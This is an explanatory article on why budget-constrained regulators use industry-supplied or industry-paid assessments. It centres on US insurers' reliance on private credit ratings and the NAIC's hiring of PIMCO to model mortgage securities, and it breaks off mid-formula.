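# Why regulators with small budgets rely on assessments supplied or paid for by industry: insurance, finance and AI

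## Why small budgets lead regulators to use other people's assessments

Regulators judge whether a bank can survive losses, whether an insurer can pay its claims, whether imported food is safe and, in the past few years, whether an advanced AI model is dangerous. Each job requires an assessment, which is a judgement of how risky or compliant a firm, product or AI model is, made for a regulator to use. A regulator's own staff can produce the assessment, but very often the regulator takes one from the firm, or from an outside party the firm pays, and then decides how far to believe it.

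Lack of money is the standard explanation for why regulators use other people's assessments, but it is only a partial one. A regulator with too few staff has to get outside help, and one with too little cash will want someone else to pay for it. Neither shortage explains why many schemes also let the firm choose the assessor.

Banks and insurers usually have a financial interest in how their risks are assessed, because they must hold some of their own funds against possible losses. The amount they must hold, called the capital requirement, is higher when their loans and bonds look riskier, so an assessment that makes these assets look safer frees funds for other uses.

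Many of those assessments start from a credit rating, a rating agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower usually pays for the rating. A regulator that uses a bond's rating to judge its risk doesn't have to do the analysis itself. *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026) says this lets US state insurance regulators "optimize their resources".

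### Three arrangements and five questions

A firm-supplied assessment comes from the regulated firm itself. *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, calls this "first-party certification". A firm-paid assessor is an outside party that assesses the firm and bills it, regardless of who chose the assessor. A regulator-hired consultant is a private party that the regulator selects and instructs.

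| Arrangement | Who makes the assessment | Who chooses that party | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm-supplied assessment | The regulated firm | Nobody; the firm does it | The firm |
| Firm-paid assessor | An outside party | Usually the firm, sometimes the regulator | The firm |
| Regulator-hired consultant | An outside party | The regulator | Usually the regulator, which may recover the cost from firms |

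A scheme can move from one row to another. Manufacturers who wanted the US Energy Star label for efficient appliances used to declare to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that their products qualified. Since 2011, they have needed a certificate from an accredited outside body (McAllister 2012, *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*). The source of the assessment changed, but the product standard and the agency in charge stayed the same.

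Five questions bring out how one case differs from another:

1. Who makes the assessment?
2. Who chooses the assessor?
3. Who pays?
4. Who can check the result?
5. How far did the public budget cause the arrangement?

The fourth question is about ability as much as legal power, because a regulator may have every right to reopen an assessment but no staff who could redo it. The fifth question is the hardest to answer, because it depends on what the regulator would have done with more money, and hardly anyone tests this.

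### From a short budget to an outside assessment

Regulators use other people's assessments in large part because they have too much to check themselves. In 2006 importers brought 9.1 million shipments of food into the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected 115,000 of them, about 1.3%, and sent 20,000 samples to a laboratory. McAllister uses these figures to argue that agencies lack the inspectors for the basic task of finding violations. ACUS similarly attributes the spread of outside assessors across federal regulation to the number of firms and products growing faster than agencies' resources.

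Hiring would fix this if regulators could recruit the right people. An examiner who can tell whether a filing is complete may be unable to rebuild the statistical model behind it, and the people who can rebuild it have better offers from banks, insurers and AI companies. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel gives higher private pay as one reason AI regulators struggle to recruit specialists. A regulator tied to civil-service pay scales can be unable to fill posts even when it has money left to spend.

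Even a well-staffed regulator starts without the evidence, because the loan files, claims history, model code and test logs are on the firm's computers. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing regimes, from the cybersecurity of nuclear plants to the accounts of listed companies, and treats access to evidence as a separate requirement from money and skill. Making an assessment from scratch costs far more than asking for the firm's result, because the regulator must obtain the data, learn how the firm's systems produced them, and repeat work the firm has already done for its own purposes.

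Outside assessments also keep costs off the public budget, since the government pays an inspector's salary but a bank pays its own assessor. ACUS advises agencies to weigh their savings against the costs to firms, which are a particular worry for small businesses, and the cost of overseeing the assessors. An agency short of money is most likely to cut this oversight, because the cut may cause no visible problems that year.

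Relying on outside assessments makes a regulator more likely to rely on them again. Staff who stop making assessments get worse at judging them. When the next new product arrives, an in-house team would have to start from nothing, so an outside assessment looks cheaper than it did the last time. Von Knebel warns that borrowed expertise may deepen a regulator's dependence if the regulator doesn't also build its own capacity.

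That argument has not been tested by measurement, and Stein and colleagues describe cases where the opposite happened. In aviation and the life sciences, public bodies kept their access to firms' information, learned from it and wrote more standardised guidelines. As they gained skill, they left more of the auditing to private parties. Delegating the work seems to do damage when regulators also give up the information.

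### The inspection arithmetic

A short calculation gives a sense of how much a thin inspection budget asks of penalties. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 filings a year and has the staff to check 10, which it draws at random. The chance that it checks any one filing is p = 10 / 1,000 = 0.01. Suppose too that a firm gains g = $1 million by shading its report, for instance by understating the risk of its loans and so holding less capital. If a check always exposes the shading, and the firm cares only about what it gains or loses on average, a penalty F deters the firm only when

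p × F ≥ g, so F ≥ g / p = $1 million / 0.01 = $100 million.

The reasoning goes back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and, in its modern form, to the economist Gary Becker in 1968. *Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) surveys the later work. Its basic formula sets the ideal fine at h / p, where h is the harm an offence does and p is the probability that the offender is caught. A calculation that starts from the firm's gain answers only the narrower question of what fine will deter the firm.

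Becker concluded that because inspectors cost money and fines do not, the state should set the fine as high as possible and cut inspections to match. With the numbers above, the regulator could dismiss nine-tenths of its examiners, check one filing a year and threaten a $1 billion penalty.

But penalties are limited, because a firm cannot pay more than it owns and few legislatures or courts will accept a fine of a hundred times the gain. If the law caps the penalty at $20 million, the expected penalty is 0.01 × $20 million = $200,000, and a firm that shades its report makes a net gain of $800,000 on average. To deter firms under that cap, the regulator needs p = 0.05, which requires 50 checks and five times the staff.

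| Situation | Chance of a check | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 random checks | 0.01 | $100 million |
| Double the budget: 20 random checks | 0.02 | $50 million |
| Ten times the budget: 100 random checks | 0.10 | $10 million |
| All 10 checks on the 50 most suspect filings | 0.20 for those 50; zero for the other 950 | $5 million for those 50; no penalty works for the rest |
| 8 checks on the 50 suspects, 2 on the rest | 0.16; about 0.002 | $6.25 million; $475 million |
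| Penalty capped at $20 million | 0.05 needed, or 50 random checks | $20 million |

Aiming the checks at the 50 suspect filings raises their chance of being checked as much as a twentyfold increase in the budget would. But the other 950 firms have no reason to fear a check if they can guess that they are off the list. A couple of random checks among them preserve some risk, though hardly enough to deter anyone.

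Errors in checking raise the penalty needed to deter shading. Let m be the chance that a check misses real shading and w the chance that it condemns an honest report. A firm that shades then expects to pay p(1 − m)F, and an honest firm expects to pay pwF. Only the difference deters shading, so the condition becomes p(1 − m − w)F ≥ g. With m = 0.4 and w = 0.1, the necessary penalty doubles from $100 million to $200 million. Low pay and missing data therefore weaken deterrence both by reducing the number of checks and by making each check less likely to detect shading.

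J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that gives some idea of how budget and targeting compare. The state's pollution board had far more plants to police than its few qualified inspectors could visit. Researchers working with the board took 960 polluting plants, randomly assigned 481 to extra inspections, and paid for enough visits to more than double the number those plants received. They also allocated the extra visits at random so that officials could not choose where to go.

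*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which extra inspections raised compliance only slightly. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimate that inspections the board chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. That estimate comes from a simulation, so it deserves less weight than the weak effect of the extra inspections, which the researchers observed directly. They also judged the board's information about pollution to be poor. A regulator in that position might do better to spend any additional money on finding out which plants to inspect.

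### What changes when the firm hires the checker

If the regulator requires every firm to hire an assessor, assessors review all 1,000 filings at no cost to the public budget. If they report shading half the time, a penalty of a little over $2 million is enough to deter it. If they never report against a client, the chance of exposure falls back to the 0.01 from the regulator's own checks, or to zero if the regulator has stopped checking.

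In 1996 Gujarat's High Court, dissatisfied with the inspections, ordered the plants with the highest pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an auditor whom the plant chose and paid. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors' readings with independent measurements at the same plants and found that 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was below the legal limit. Many audits sold for less than it would have cost to take the readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them. The state's pollution board thought the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

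The researchers then changed the terms for about half of 473 plants. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor it could not refuse, paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat a fifth of the readings, and in the second year the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the four changes were made together, nobody can say which had the most effect, and the researchers caution that another industry or country might respond differently. Still, private auditors took the readings in both groups, and some of the same auditors worked in both. They reported more honestly when the plant no longer chose or paid them and someone might repeat their readings.

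Suppose 20 assessors handle 50 filings each, and the regulator uses its 10 checks to redo one randomly chosen filing from each of 10 randomly chosen assessors. An assessor who is too lenient on k of 50 filings has a 0.5 × k / 50, or k / 100, chance of exposure. An assessor who is lenient on every filing has a 50% chance of exposure, and the penalty can be the loss of the whole business. For an assessor who does one client a single favour, the chance is 1%, the same as if the regulator had checked 10 of the 1,000 filings directly. Repeat checks therefore work well against habitual leniency but do almost nothing to prevent an occasional favour, which may well go to the largest client.

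### Information capture

A regulator can use other people's assessments only if it can read what it receives, which the legal scholar Wagner (2010) doubts in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*. Wagner uses "information capture" to mean gaining control over a regulator's decisions through an excess of information and the time and money needed to deal with it. The main example is rule-making at the EPA. The law obliges the agency to consider every submission, and no participant has a reason to submit less. Letters, technical comments, follow-up memoranda and petitions pile up for overstretched staff. Groups with less money drop out because they cannot afford to keep reading, so the agency loses people who might have told it which submissions to ignore.

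Older accounts of regulatory capture assumed that industry had tempted or worn down an official. The mechanism Wagner describes works even on officials who are determined to resist it, and it can work when firms intend no manipulation. Von Knebel extends the term to selection, where a firm shows the regulator only part of its evidence. Both forms are distinguished from "materialist" capture, which works through campaign donations or job offers, and from "cultural" capture, in which regulators come to see the industry's people as part of their own group.

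Wagner was writing about rulemaking, but reviewing a firm's assessment of its own risks strains staff time in much the same way. An examiner with a week to review two thousand pages of model documentation can check the arithmetic. Working out what the firm left out takes longer and often requires data that the firm did not send.

More staff would help regulators read what participants send, but Wagner mainly blames the lack of any rule requiring participants to condense it. A regulator would need little new money to require a short standard form with the main assumptions on one page.

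### Explanations that compete with the budget

A small budget is only one reason regulators use outside assessments, and for some arrangements it may be a minor one. A bank knows its borrowers better than even a well-funded supervisor will, so it would make little sense for the supervisor to ignore that knowledge and build a cruder assessment from scratch. On this view, the firm's assessment is a sensible starting point, and the regulator should spend its money on testing it.

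Private assessors may also be better at the job. McAllister points to a large private inspection industry, where some leading firms began in the 1800s by checking for marine insurers whether ships were seaworthy. Its staff already have the skills, and firms may be franker with an inspector who cannot fine them. Stein and colleagues find that assessors chosen by the firm have more flexible resources than public bodies, but rate them lower on independence because an assessor who wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Speed may be worth that risk where thousands of similar products need routine tests, but it is harder to justify where one wrong answer could do great harm.

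Lobbying can also explain why regulators rely on industry's assessments. Von Knebel cites Boeing, which lobbied for decades to be allowed to certify its own work, and the large rating agencies, which lobbied for rules that kept competitors out. Where lobbying produced such a scheme, it may also have kept the regulator's budget small. Private certification sometimes fills a void where government is, in The Regulatory Review's words, "unwilling or unable to regulate", and it is hard to tell from outside which of the two is true.

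Avoiding blame gives officials another reason to use outside assessments. A regulator that approves a product on its own analysis takes the blame if the product fails, whereas one that relied on a well-known assessor, under a procedure the legislature approved, can cite both in its defense. This motive is hard to document because nobody writes it down, and no budget increase would remove it.

One way to tell why a regulator relies on industry's assessments is to ask what it would do with twice the money. If the obstacle was the volume of work or the pay it could offer, it should bring work back in house. If the reason was the firm's knowledge, it should keep using the firm's assessment but check it more thoroughly. If the reason was lobbying or a wish to avoid blame, very little should change. Real cases usually mix these reasons, and the evidence that helps separate them is what the regulator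 asked for, what it got, and what it did when its budget rose.

In the nine cases that Stein and colleagues compared, public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the risks were critical and the firms few, as in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation. They add that public attention to an industry's risks makes it easier to build up public staff. Nine cases cannot establish causes, and the study did not measure whether the regimes worked. But the pattern fits the idea that governments fund in-house assessment when they think a failure would be bad enough.

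### Levies, and budgets that are small by choice

Many financial regulators are funded largely or wholly by levies, which are compulsory charges on the firms they regulate. Scarce tax money therefore does not explain the limits on their budgets. Hiring another fifty examiners would raise the levy on banks or insurers rather than take money from schools or hospitals. These firms can generally afford the increase, but they are also well placed to oppose it. The increase also needs approval, and legislatures often keep control of a regulator's budget, headcount or pay scales even when taxpayers contribute nothing.

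US state insurance departments collected $29.8 billion in revenue from the industry in 2021, according to the annual survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' joint body (NAIC, 2022). Their budgets came to 5.46% of that sum, down from 6.76% in 2012. For every $100 that customers paid in premiums, government took in about $1.01 from insurers and spent about six cents regulating them.

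Much of the revenue is ordinary tax, and states have other uses for it, but doubling every department's budget would have taken only about another 5% of what the industry was already paying. Where departments were short of money, it was because legislatures preferred to spend it elsewhere.

A regulator that can charge firms a levy for its own examiners could in principle also charge them for an outside assessor that the regulator chooses. Public money would not fund the assessment, and the firm would lose its say over who does the work. So although a tight budget is a fair reason to make the firm pay, it is a poor reason to let the firm choose the assessor.

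## Credit ratings in the rules for US insurers

Bonds make up more than 60% of US life insurers' assets, and state regulators need a risk grade for each one. That grade, the NAIC designation, determines how much capital the insurer must hold against the bond. Until the end of 2021, the NAIC set capital charges for only six designations, so an insurer held as much capital against an A− bond as against a much safer AAA one. A reform then gave each notch of the rating scale its own charge.

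| Rating of a $100 million bond | Capital required before the reform | Capital required after it |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | $0.39 million | $0.16 million |
| A− | $0.39 million | $1.02 million |
| BBB | $1.26 million | about $1.5 million |
| BB+ | $4.46 million | $3.15 million |
| BB− | $4.46 million | $6.02 million |

Most of these charges come from *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026). The current BBB figure comes from The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. A rating of BBB instead of BB+ cuts an insurer's capital requirement by more than half, so the choice of who assigns the rating matters a good deal to the insurer.

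### Two routes to a designation

In the slower route, the insurer files documents about the bond with the NAIC's Securities Valuation Office, where credit analysts study them and assign a designation. The quicker route, called filing exemption, applies if a recognised agency has rated the bond. The NAIC then converts the rating into the matching designation, and no analyst at the office reviews it.

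A rating agency gains recognition by registering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, and then applying to the NAIC. The NAIC adds it to a list without "selecting, approving or certifying" it, according to the NAIC's *Rating Agencies* (2024). After the 2008 financial crisis showed how badly agencies had rated mortgage securities, Congress told federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules. State insurance regulators stopped using ratings for mortgage securities in 2009 but kept them for most other bonds.

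### How the exemption came in

Marc Perlman, an NAIC lawyer, told state regulators the history of the exemption in December 2023 (minutes in NAIC, *Valuation of Securities (E) Task Force*, 2023). In 1909 the state commissioners paid a Wall Street stock expert $5,000 to value insurers' investments. They later gave the work to Poor's, a forerunner of the rating agency S&P, and then to Moody's. The commissioners hired all three as consultants. They set up their own office during the Second World War, when Moody's was too busy with war work to extend its contract.

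From 1990, that office converted agencies' ratings into designations, but it could lower any designation. Insurers still had to file nearly every security they bought, so the office could see what they were investing in even when it did no analysis of its own.

The office's workload came up at almost every step from there to the exemption. In 1988 an advisory group urged the office to use existing credit research to screen out the safest bonds, because its resources were limited. The group's members included staff of Moody's and S&P, which sold such research. In 1996 insurers' trade associations wrote to the NAIC that the office lacked resources and that they were dissatisfied with its efficiency. The office's 1997 manual listed the need to "conserve limited regulatory resources" as one reason for using ratings. The NAIC commissioned a report from the accounting firm KPMG, and from January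 2000 it let insurers stop filing many highly rated bonds.

Perlman could not find the KPMG report, so he inferred the link between its advice and the exemption from later minutes. He was also speaking to regulators who were deciding whether to restore the office's power over ratings, and he presented restoring it as a return to normal practice. The wording of the 1997 manual is better evidence because it was written at the time.

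The exemption took its full form in 2004, following a proposal from New York's insurance department. Supporters argued that the office rarely overruled a rating, and that its few staff would do more good looking for new kinds of risk. Some supporters objected to a companion proposal that insurers grade their own unrated bonds, because they thought competitive pressure would compromise the grades. But the new rule accepted private ratings, which the office had reviewed in full since 1996. Insurance Journal (2003) quoted one insurers' association applauding the change as "regulatory streamlining".

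Filings in the newly exempt category fell from 24,790 in 2003 to 4,097 in 2004, according to ThinkAdvisor's *NAIC Waives Assessment* (2005). The exemption reduced the office's work but also threatened its income, because the office had been charging insurers a fee for each filing. Under an agreement that Insurance Journal (2005) describes as "revenue-neutral", insurers were to pay a fixed $1.58 million for 2004 to make up the difference. The NAIC later waived the second instalment because insurers had kept filing thousands of exempt securities and paying the fees.

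That agreement makes it hard to blame a lack of public money. The office was short of staff, but the industry already funded it and had agreed to replace the fees insurers would no longer owe. Regulators could have asked for the same money, or more, to hire analysts, but they and the insurers preferred fewer reviews.

At the time, Moody's warned that once regulators relied on ratings, issuers would care more about getting a high one than an accurate one. Some of the office's staff worried about losing sight of what insurers were buying. In an issue paper, the NAIC (2020) conceded that it had "very little oversight" of the ratings behind the vast majority of insurers' investments. In March 2026, Sonnichsen and colleagues, who work for the NAIC, acknowledged that regulators, who use ratings to "optimize their resources", had been relying on the agencies "with no oversight", since SEC registration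 was the only condition for joining the list.

### Who pays for a private letter rating

The borrower usually pays for a public rating, but anyone can read it, so investors and rival agencies can notice if it is lenient. A private letter rating goes only to the investors or issuer concerned, yet it counts for as much as a public rating in the capital rules.

Drexler and Polacek, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, treat the investor as paying for these letters. The rating agency KBRA discloses that it takes payment from issuers, insurers, guarantors and underwriters of debt securities. The agency is therefore either paid by the insurer or working for the insurer's borrower, and the regulator has no part in choosing it.

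Earlier research found that agencies paid by investors rated more strictly than those paid by issuers, which makes sense if investors want help deciding whether to buy. An insurer also wants to know whether to buy, but it can analyze the risk itself and still prefer a generous rating, because the rating sets its capital requirement. Drexler and Polacek argue that this reverses the usual incentive for investor-paid agencies to rate strictly.

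Insurers say they use private ratings for confidentiality, and KBRA and its competitor Morningstar DBRS say they apply the same standards to private and public ratings. Those two firms and Egan-Jones issue most of the private ratings that life insurers use. According to International Monetary Fund figures reported by Institutional Investor, the three largest agencies rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by specialised firms rose from about 2,000 to about 7,000.

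The NAIC has tightened its filing requirements for private ratings in stages. Insurers first had to prove that a private rating existed, and since 2022 they have had to file the rating agency's report explaining it. From 2024, a bond without this report could carry a capital charge of 23.8%. Even so, "a very large number" of private ratings lacked the report at one year-end, after which NAIC staff (2025) proposed a new 90-day deadline.

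### How far private ratings understate risk

The NAIC's own analysts made the most direct comparison, using 109 securities that the valuation office had graded and that later received a private rating. The private rating was three notches higher on average, according to The Royal Gazette. In their report, which ThinkAdvisor covered in *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024), the analysts warned that using such ratings without adjustment could leave insurers undercapitalised. The industry objected, and the NAIC withdrew the report for "further editorial work". It had not published a replacement by June 2026. Gschossmann and colleagues date the withdrawal to May 2025, though KBRA's account suggests 2024.

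KBRA points out that insurers held 8,152 privately rated securities, so the sample covered little more than 1% of them. A random sample of 109 would still have been informative, but this one was not random. An insurer has most reason to seek a second rating when it dislikes the first, and little reason to use one that comes out lower. The average gap across all private ratings is therefore probably smaller. The comparison does show how much an insurer can gain by having a bond rated privately instead of by the regulator.

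Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School studied the whole market in *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026). Using insurers' annual filings, they found that privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to about 12% of bond portfolios. Among bonds with the same designation, insurers later recorded impairments (write-downs for losses they did not expect to recover) about twice as often on privately rated bonds as on publicly rated ones, though the rate was still below 1% in fairly calm years. Agencies also downgraded the privately rated bonds less often.

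The researchers estimated that the difference was two to three notches and that insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital if private ratings matched the bonds' performance. They also found that, among bonds that moved from the valuation office's review to a private rating, upgrades were more than four times as common as downgrades. This result agrees with the NAIC's withdrawn comparison and has the same selection problem.

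KBRA published a reply by three of its staff, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026). They object that an impairment is an accounting decision that can occur without a default, and that the researchers gave a one-dollar write-down the same weight as one of several million. These are fair criticisms of the measure, but they would explain the gap only if insurers wrote down privately rated bonds more readily than publicly rated ones, and KBRA's staff offer no evidence that they do.

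Their point about the missing agency names is stronger. The filings do not identify who rated each bond, so the researchers cannot rule out that a few lenient agencies or a different mix of assets explains the result. They also inferred the two-notch gap from impairments, rather than observing it on each bond, and applied it to every private rating. On KBRA's reading, however, the clearest evidence came from bonds below investment grade, about a tenth of the total.

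KBRA's staff also argue that the shortfall, which they put at about $4 billion, is too small to matter. It equals roughly 0.5% of the industry's capital and would lower the industry's overall capital ratio from 868% to 830% of the regulatory benchmark. These figures are less reassuring about individual insurers than about the industry as a whole, because some insurers hold more than a fifth of their rated portfolios in privately rated assets.

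The 2021 reform gave researchers a way to test why insurers use private ratings. Gschossmann and colleagues applied the new capital charges to each insurer's pre-reform portfolio to see whose capital requirement would rise most, then compared how portfolios changed. An insurer one standard deviation more exposed to the reform raised its share of privately rated bonds by 0.77 percentage points, compared with an average share of 1.57% before the reform. The shift was largest among insurers with little spare capital. If insurers simply wanted less tradable assets, the more exposed ones should also have shifted toward privately placed bonds with public ratings, but they did not.

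The same researchers found that, among bonds a company issued in a single quarter, those with private ratings carried a capital charge about 1.9 percentage points lower. Correcting for such differences removed about half of the reform's apparent reduction in portfolio risk. However, the reform cannot explain most of the market's growth. The researchers attribute about $33 billion of extra demand to it by the end of 2024, or about 8% of the privately rated bonds that life insurers then held.

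Drexler and Polacek first compared the interest paid by some 57,000 securities that life insurers bought between 2020 and 2025. Privately rated securities paid 1.26 percentage points more than comparable publicly rated ones with the same rating. Investors normally ask for about that much extra interest to accept a rating three notches lower. But they also ask for more when a bond is hard to sell, and a credit rating is supposed to measure only the risk of default.

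So the two economists separated the causes of the extra interest. Across the whole sample, privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default, a difference of about one rating notch that was only weakly significant. One notch would explain about 0.57 points of the extra interest, and the cost of selling an entire issue accounted for about another 0.47. The default gap was 1.3 points, or three notches, among the safer half of the bonds, and they found no gap among the riskier half.

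Those estimates rest on only 64 defaults among privately rated issues. They may also be too low. Drexler and Polacek counted a bond as defaulted when insurers reported it in the lowest designation. An exempt bond's designation comes from its rating, so its default would be counted late if the rating agency was slow to downgrade it.

Together, the studies make it likely that private ratings are too generous by one to three notches, but they disagree about which bonds are most affected and when the effect occurred. The Chicago economists find the problem among safer bonds, whereas KBRA reads the Columbia results as strongest among riskier ones. In the Chicago data, the insurers that the reform hit hardest moved into private ratings from 2018, and the effect had vanished by 2025. Gschossmann and colleagues find that it began around 2021 and kept growing. If the Chicago dates are right, the requirement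 to file an explanation may have discouraged lenient ratings at very little public cost, as Drexler and Polacek suggest.

### The power to challenge a rating

In November 2024 the NAIC adopted a procedure for setting aside a credit rating. It was due to start in January 2026, but the necessary software was not working until that summer.

A review begins when a state regulator or someone on the valuation office's staff flags an exempt bond whose designation looks unreasonable. If the office's credit committee agrees, it asks every insurer that holds the bond for information. The insurers have 45 days to reply and may get 45 more. The office's analysts then do a full analysis and discuss it with the insurers and anyone the insurers bring in, including the rating agency.

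The committee next decides on its own designation. It can take the matter further only if the agency's rating differs from that designation by at least three notches. A group of state regulators then hears both sides and votes in private. If they reject the rating, the insurer can use one from another recognised agency, if there is one. Otherwise the office's designation applies. The insurer may ask to use the rejected rating again in any later year.

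An earlier draft protected insurers differently, by letting one that disagreed with the office pay for a blind review by an outside party acceptable to the NAIC. A result within one notch of the agency's would have restored the rating, so one firm-paid assessor would have settled a dispute about another. Under the nine steps that Sonnichsen and colleagues set out in March 2026, regulators make the decision.

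The three-notch threshold keeps the office from disputing ordinary differences of opinion, but most of the inflation that the studies report would fall at or below it. Suppose an agency rates a $100 million bond BBB and the office thinks BB+ is right. The rating stands because the gap is only two notches, and the insurer holds about $1.5 million in capital against the bond instead of $3.15 million.

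### How often 23 analysts could use it

NAIC's *Investment Analysis Office Staff and Responsibilities* (2026) lists 23 credit analysts in the valuation office, four of them supervisors. KBRA's count of privately rated securities works out to about 350 per analyst, not including the bonds that still need an ordinary review.

Nobody has published how long a challenge takes. If the analysis took one person three weeks, challenging 1% of those securities in a year would occupy about five of the 19 non-supervisory analysts, and the office would have to give up other work. Sonnichsen and colleagues expect "very limited use" of the power, only in the most egregious cases.

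Rare checks can still deter if the penalty is heavy, but none of the nine steps includes a fine. An insurer that loses a challenge has to hold the capital it should have held all along, and it keeps whatever it gained before the review. A sudden rise in its capital requirement might hurt, especially if it has little spare capital, but for most insurers a 1% chance of that is a weak reason to turn down a generous rating.

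Better targeting would help more than a few extra analysts. Drexler and Polacek found that once they accounted for a bond's interest rate, knowing that it had a private rating added almost no information about its chance of default, so buyers had already priced in the risk that the rating missed. The NAIC may consider yields when it looks for unreasonable ratings, and a computer can rank thousands of bonds by yield in an afternoon. Some bonds would rank high only because they are hard to sell, so analysts would still have to separate these from the risky ones.

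In June 2026 intruders got into the NAIC's systems and took data that included information from rating agencies. Some agencies stopped sending their ratings, and from 18 June the NAIC had to suspend designations based on ratings. The office had no means of grading the exempt bonds itself in the meantime. The feeds were back by 6 August, but the NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force* (2026) records a "significant backlog" that the office hoped to clear by the end of the year.

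Regulators with more staff would not necessarily take back the work of assessing securities. In 2023 regulators decided that the NAIC should model collateralised loan obligations (securities backed by pools of company loans) instead of relying on ratings. They then asked the American Academy of Actuaries to study the model, and the academy recommended keeping the ratings and changing the capital charges. In August 2026 a working group proposed returning these securities to filing exemption.

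### Checking the agencies

Challenging ratings one at a time is slow, and there are only about ten agencies, so the NAIC also plans to assess each agency. It put a due diligence framework for this out for comment in May 2026. An agency with persistent problems could lose its place on the list, which would penalize the agency itself much more heavily than losing one rating.

Insurers' associations supported the idea at the August meeting but asked for a say before regulators act against a rating agency, since insurers' capital requirements could change suddenly. Some commenters feared that the NAIC would end up regulating agencies, which federal law reserves for the SEC. Jake Garn of Utah, who chairs the working group, answered that the group would not tell agencies what methods to use and was only becoming a better-informed user of ratings.

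The agencies mainly wanted to limit the tests. KBRA asked the NAIC to concentrate on an agency's governance and analytical process and not to push agencies towards the same opinions. Fitch proposed judging each agency against its own record of defaults, as bank supervisors in the European Union and Britain do, without comparing it with rivals or market prices. Default records are the right test in principle, but private ratings have grown so quickly during calm years that there are few defaults to study. Comparisons with other graders and with market prices revealed the inflation.

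The valuation office has one manager assigned to this work. In August the working group told NAIC staff to revise the framework with the accounting firm PwC, so a consultant hired by the regulator is helping to design the checks on assessors paid by firms. The group had not adopted a framework by then. A second NAIC working group received an application from another agency, Pacific Credit Rating, and passed it to the first group to consider once the framework is in place.

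## Asset managers hired to assess insurers' mortgage securities

Mortgage-backed securities are the large exception to the NAIC's use of ratings. They pay investors from the instalments on a pool of mortgages. By 2009, the rating agencies had downgraded nearly 70% of those they once rated AAA to below investment grade. Under the existing rules, life insurers' capital requirement for these securities would have risen from about $2 billion to more than $14 billion, according to NAIC's *Structured Securities Project* (2024).

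Instead of relying on ratings, the NAIC hired an investment manager, PIMCO, to estimate how much each residential mortgage security would lose. In 2010 it hired another, BlackRock, to do the same for commercial mortgage securities. The assessments excluded securities guaranteed by the federal mortgage agencies.

### Who asked, who chose and who paid

The idea came from the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group. ThinkAdvisor's *ACLI Model RMBS Losses* (2009) reports the group's complaint that ratings reflected only the chance of default, not the amount an investor would lose. A security likely to miss the last 2% of its payments could get the same grade as one likely to pay nothing. Regulators had their own doubts about ratings, and at an NAIC hearing that autumn even the rating agencies' representatives told them not to rely on ratings for regulation.

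More than 20 firms bid for the work. NAIC staff and the consulting firm Oliver Wyman examined 11 of them, and the NAIC chose PIMCO in mid-November. The NAIC kept the price and the losing bidders' names secret, PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC Taps PIMCO to Help Assess Value of Insurers' Mortgage-Backed Securities* (2009) reported. J. Robert Hunter of the Consumer Federation of America objected that public bodies normally disclose bidders on request. The NAIC replied that it is not a public entity, although its members are state officials.

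Another consumer group, the Center for Economic Justice, wanted regulators to value the securities themselves. ProgramBusiness' *BlackRock Up for Role Rating Risk at Insurers* reports that regulators said the "huge cost" of expanding the NAIC's valuation office made this impractical in the short term. But insurers were going to pay for the consultant through fees to the NAIC, and they could have paid for analysts the same way. Time was the more serious obstacle, since the NAIC needed estimates for some 18,000 securities within about six weeks of choosing PIMCO.

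That explains the first contract better than the later ones. The NAIC (2025) budget for 2026 still includes $2.95 million for outside modelling. Insurers pay $85 for each residential security and $115 for each commercial one, and the NAIC expects $13.1 million in revenue from structured securities, which includes some sales to other buyers. State members' dues make up only $2.6 million of the NAIC's $175 million in operating revenue, so taxpayers would save little however it did the work.

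### From a loss estimate to a capital requirement

PIMCO estimated each security's losses under five economic scenarios. The NAIC itself adopted the assumptions, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2009). House prices fell by 33% from peak to trough in the mildest scenario and by 61% in the harshest (ThinkAdvisor, *RMBS Scenario to Include 17% Unemployment Rate*, 2009). *Replacing Ratings* (Becker and Opp, 2013) gives the weight of each scenario. The weights appear below with invented losses for a security with a face value of $100 million.

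| Scenario | Weight | Loss | Amount the security pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 2.5% | $5 million | $95 million |
| Mild | 22.5% | $15 million | $85 million |
| Base | 50% | $30 million | $70 million |
| Harsh | 22.5% | $45 million | $55 million |
| Harshest | 2.5% | $55 million | $45 million |

Multiplying each loss by its weight and adding the results gives an expected loss of $30 million. Subtracting that from the face value gives $70 million, which the NAIC called the intrinsic price. The real calculation also discounts future losses.

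The next step compares the intrinsic price with the carrying value, which is the value of the security in the insurer's accounts:

gap = (carrying value − intrinsic price) / carrying value.

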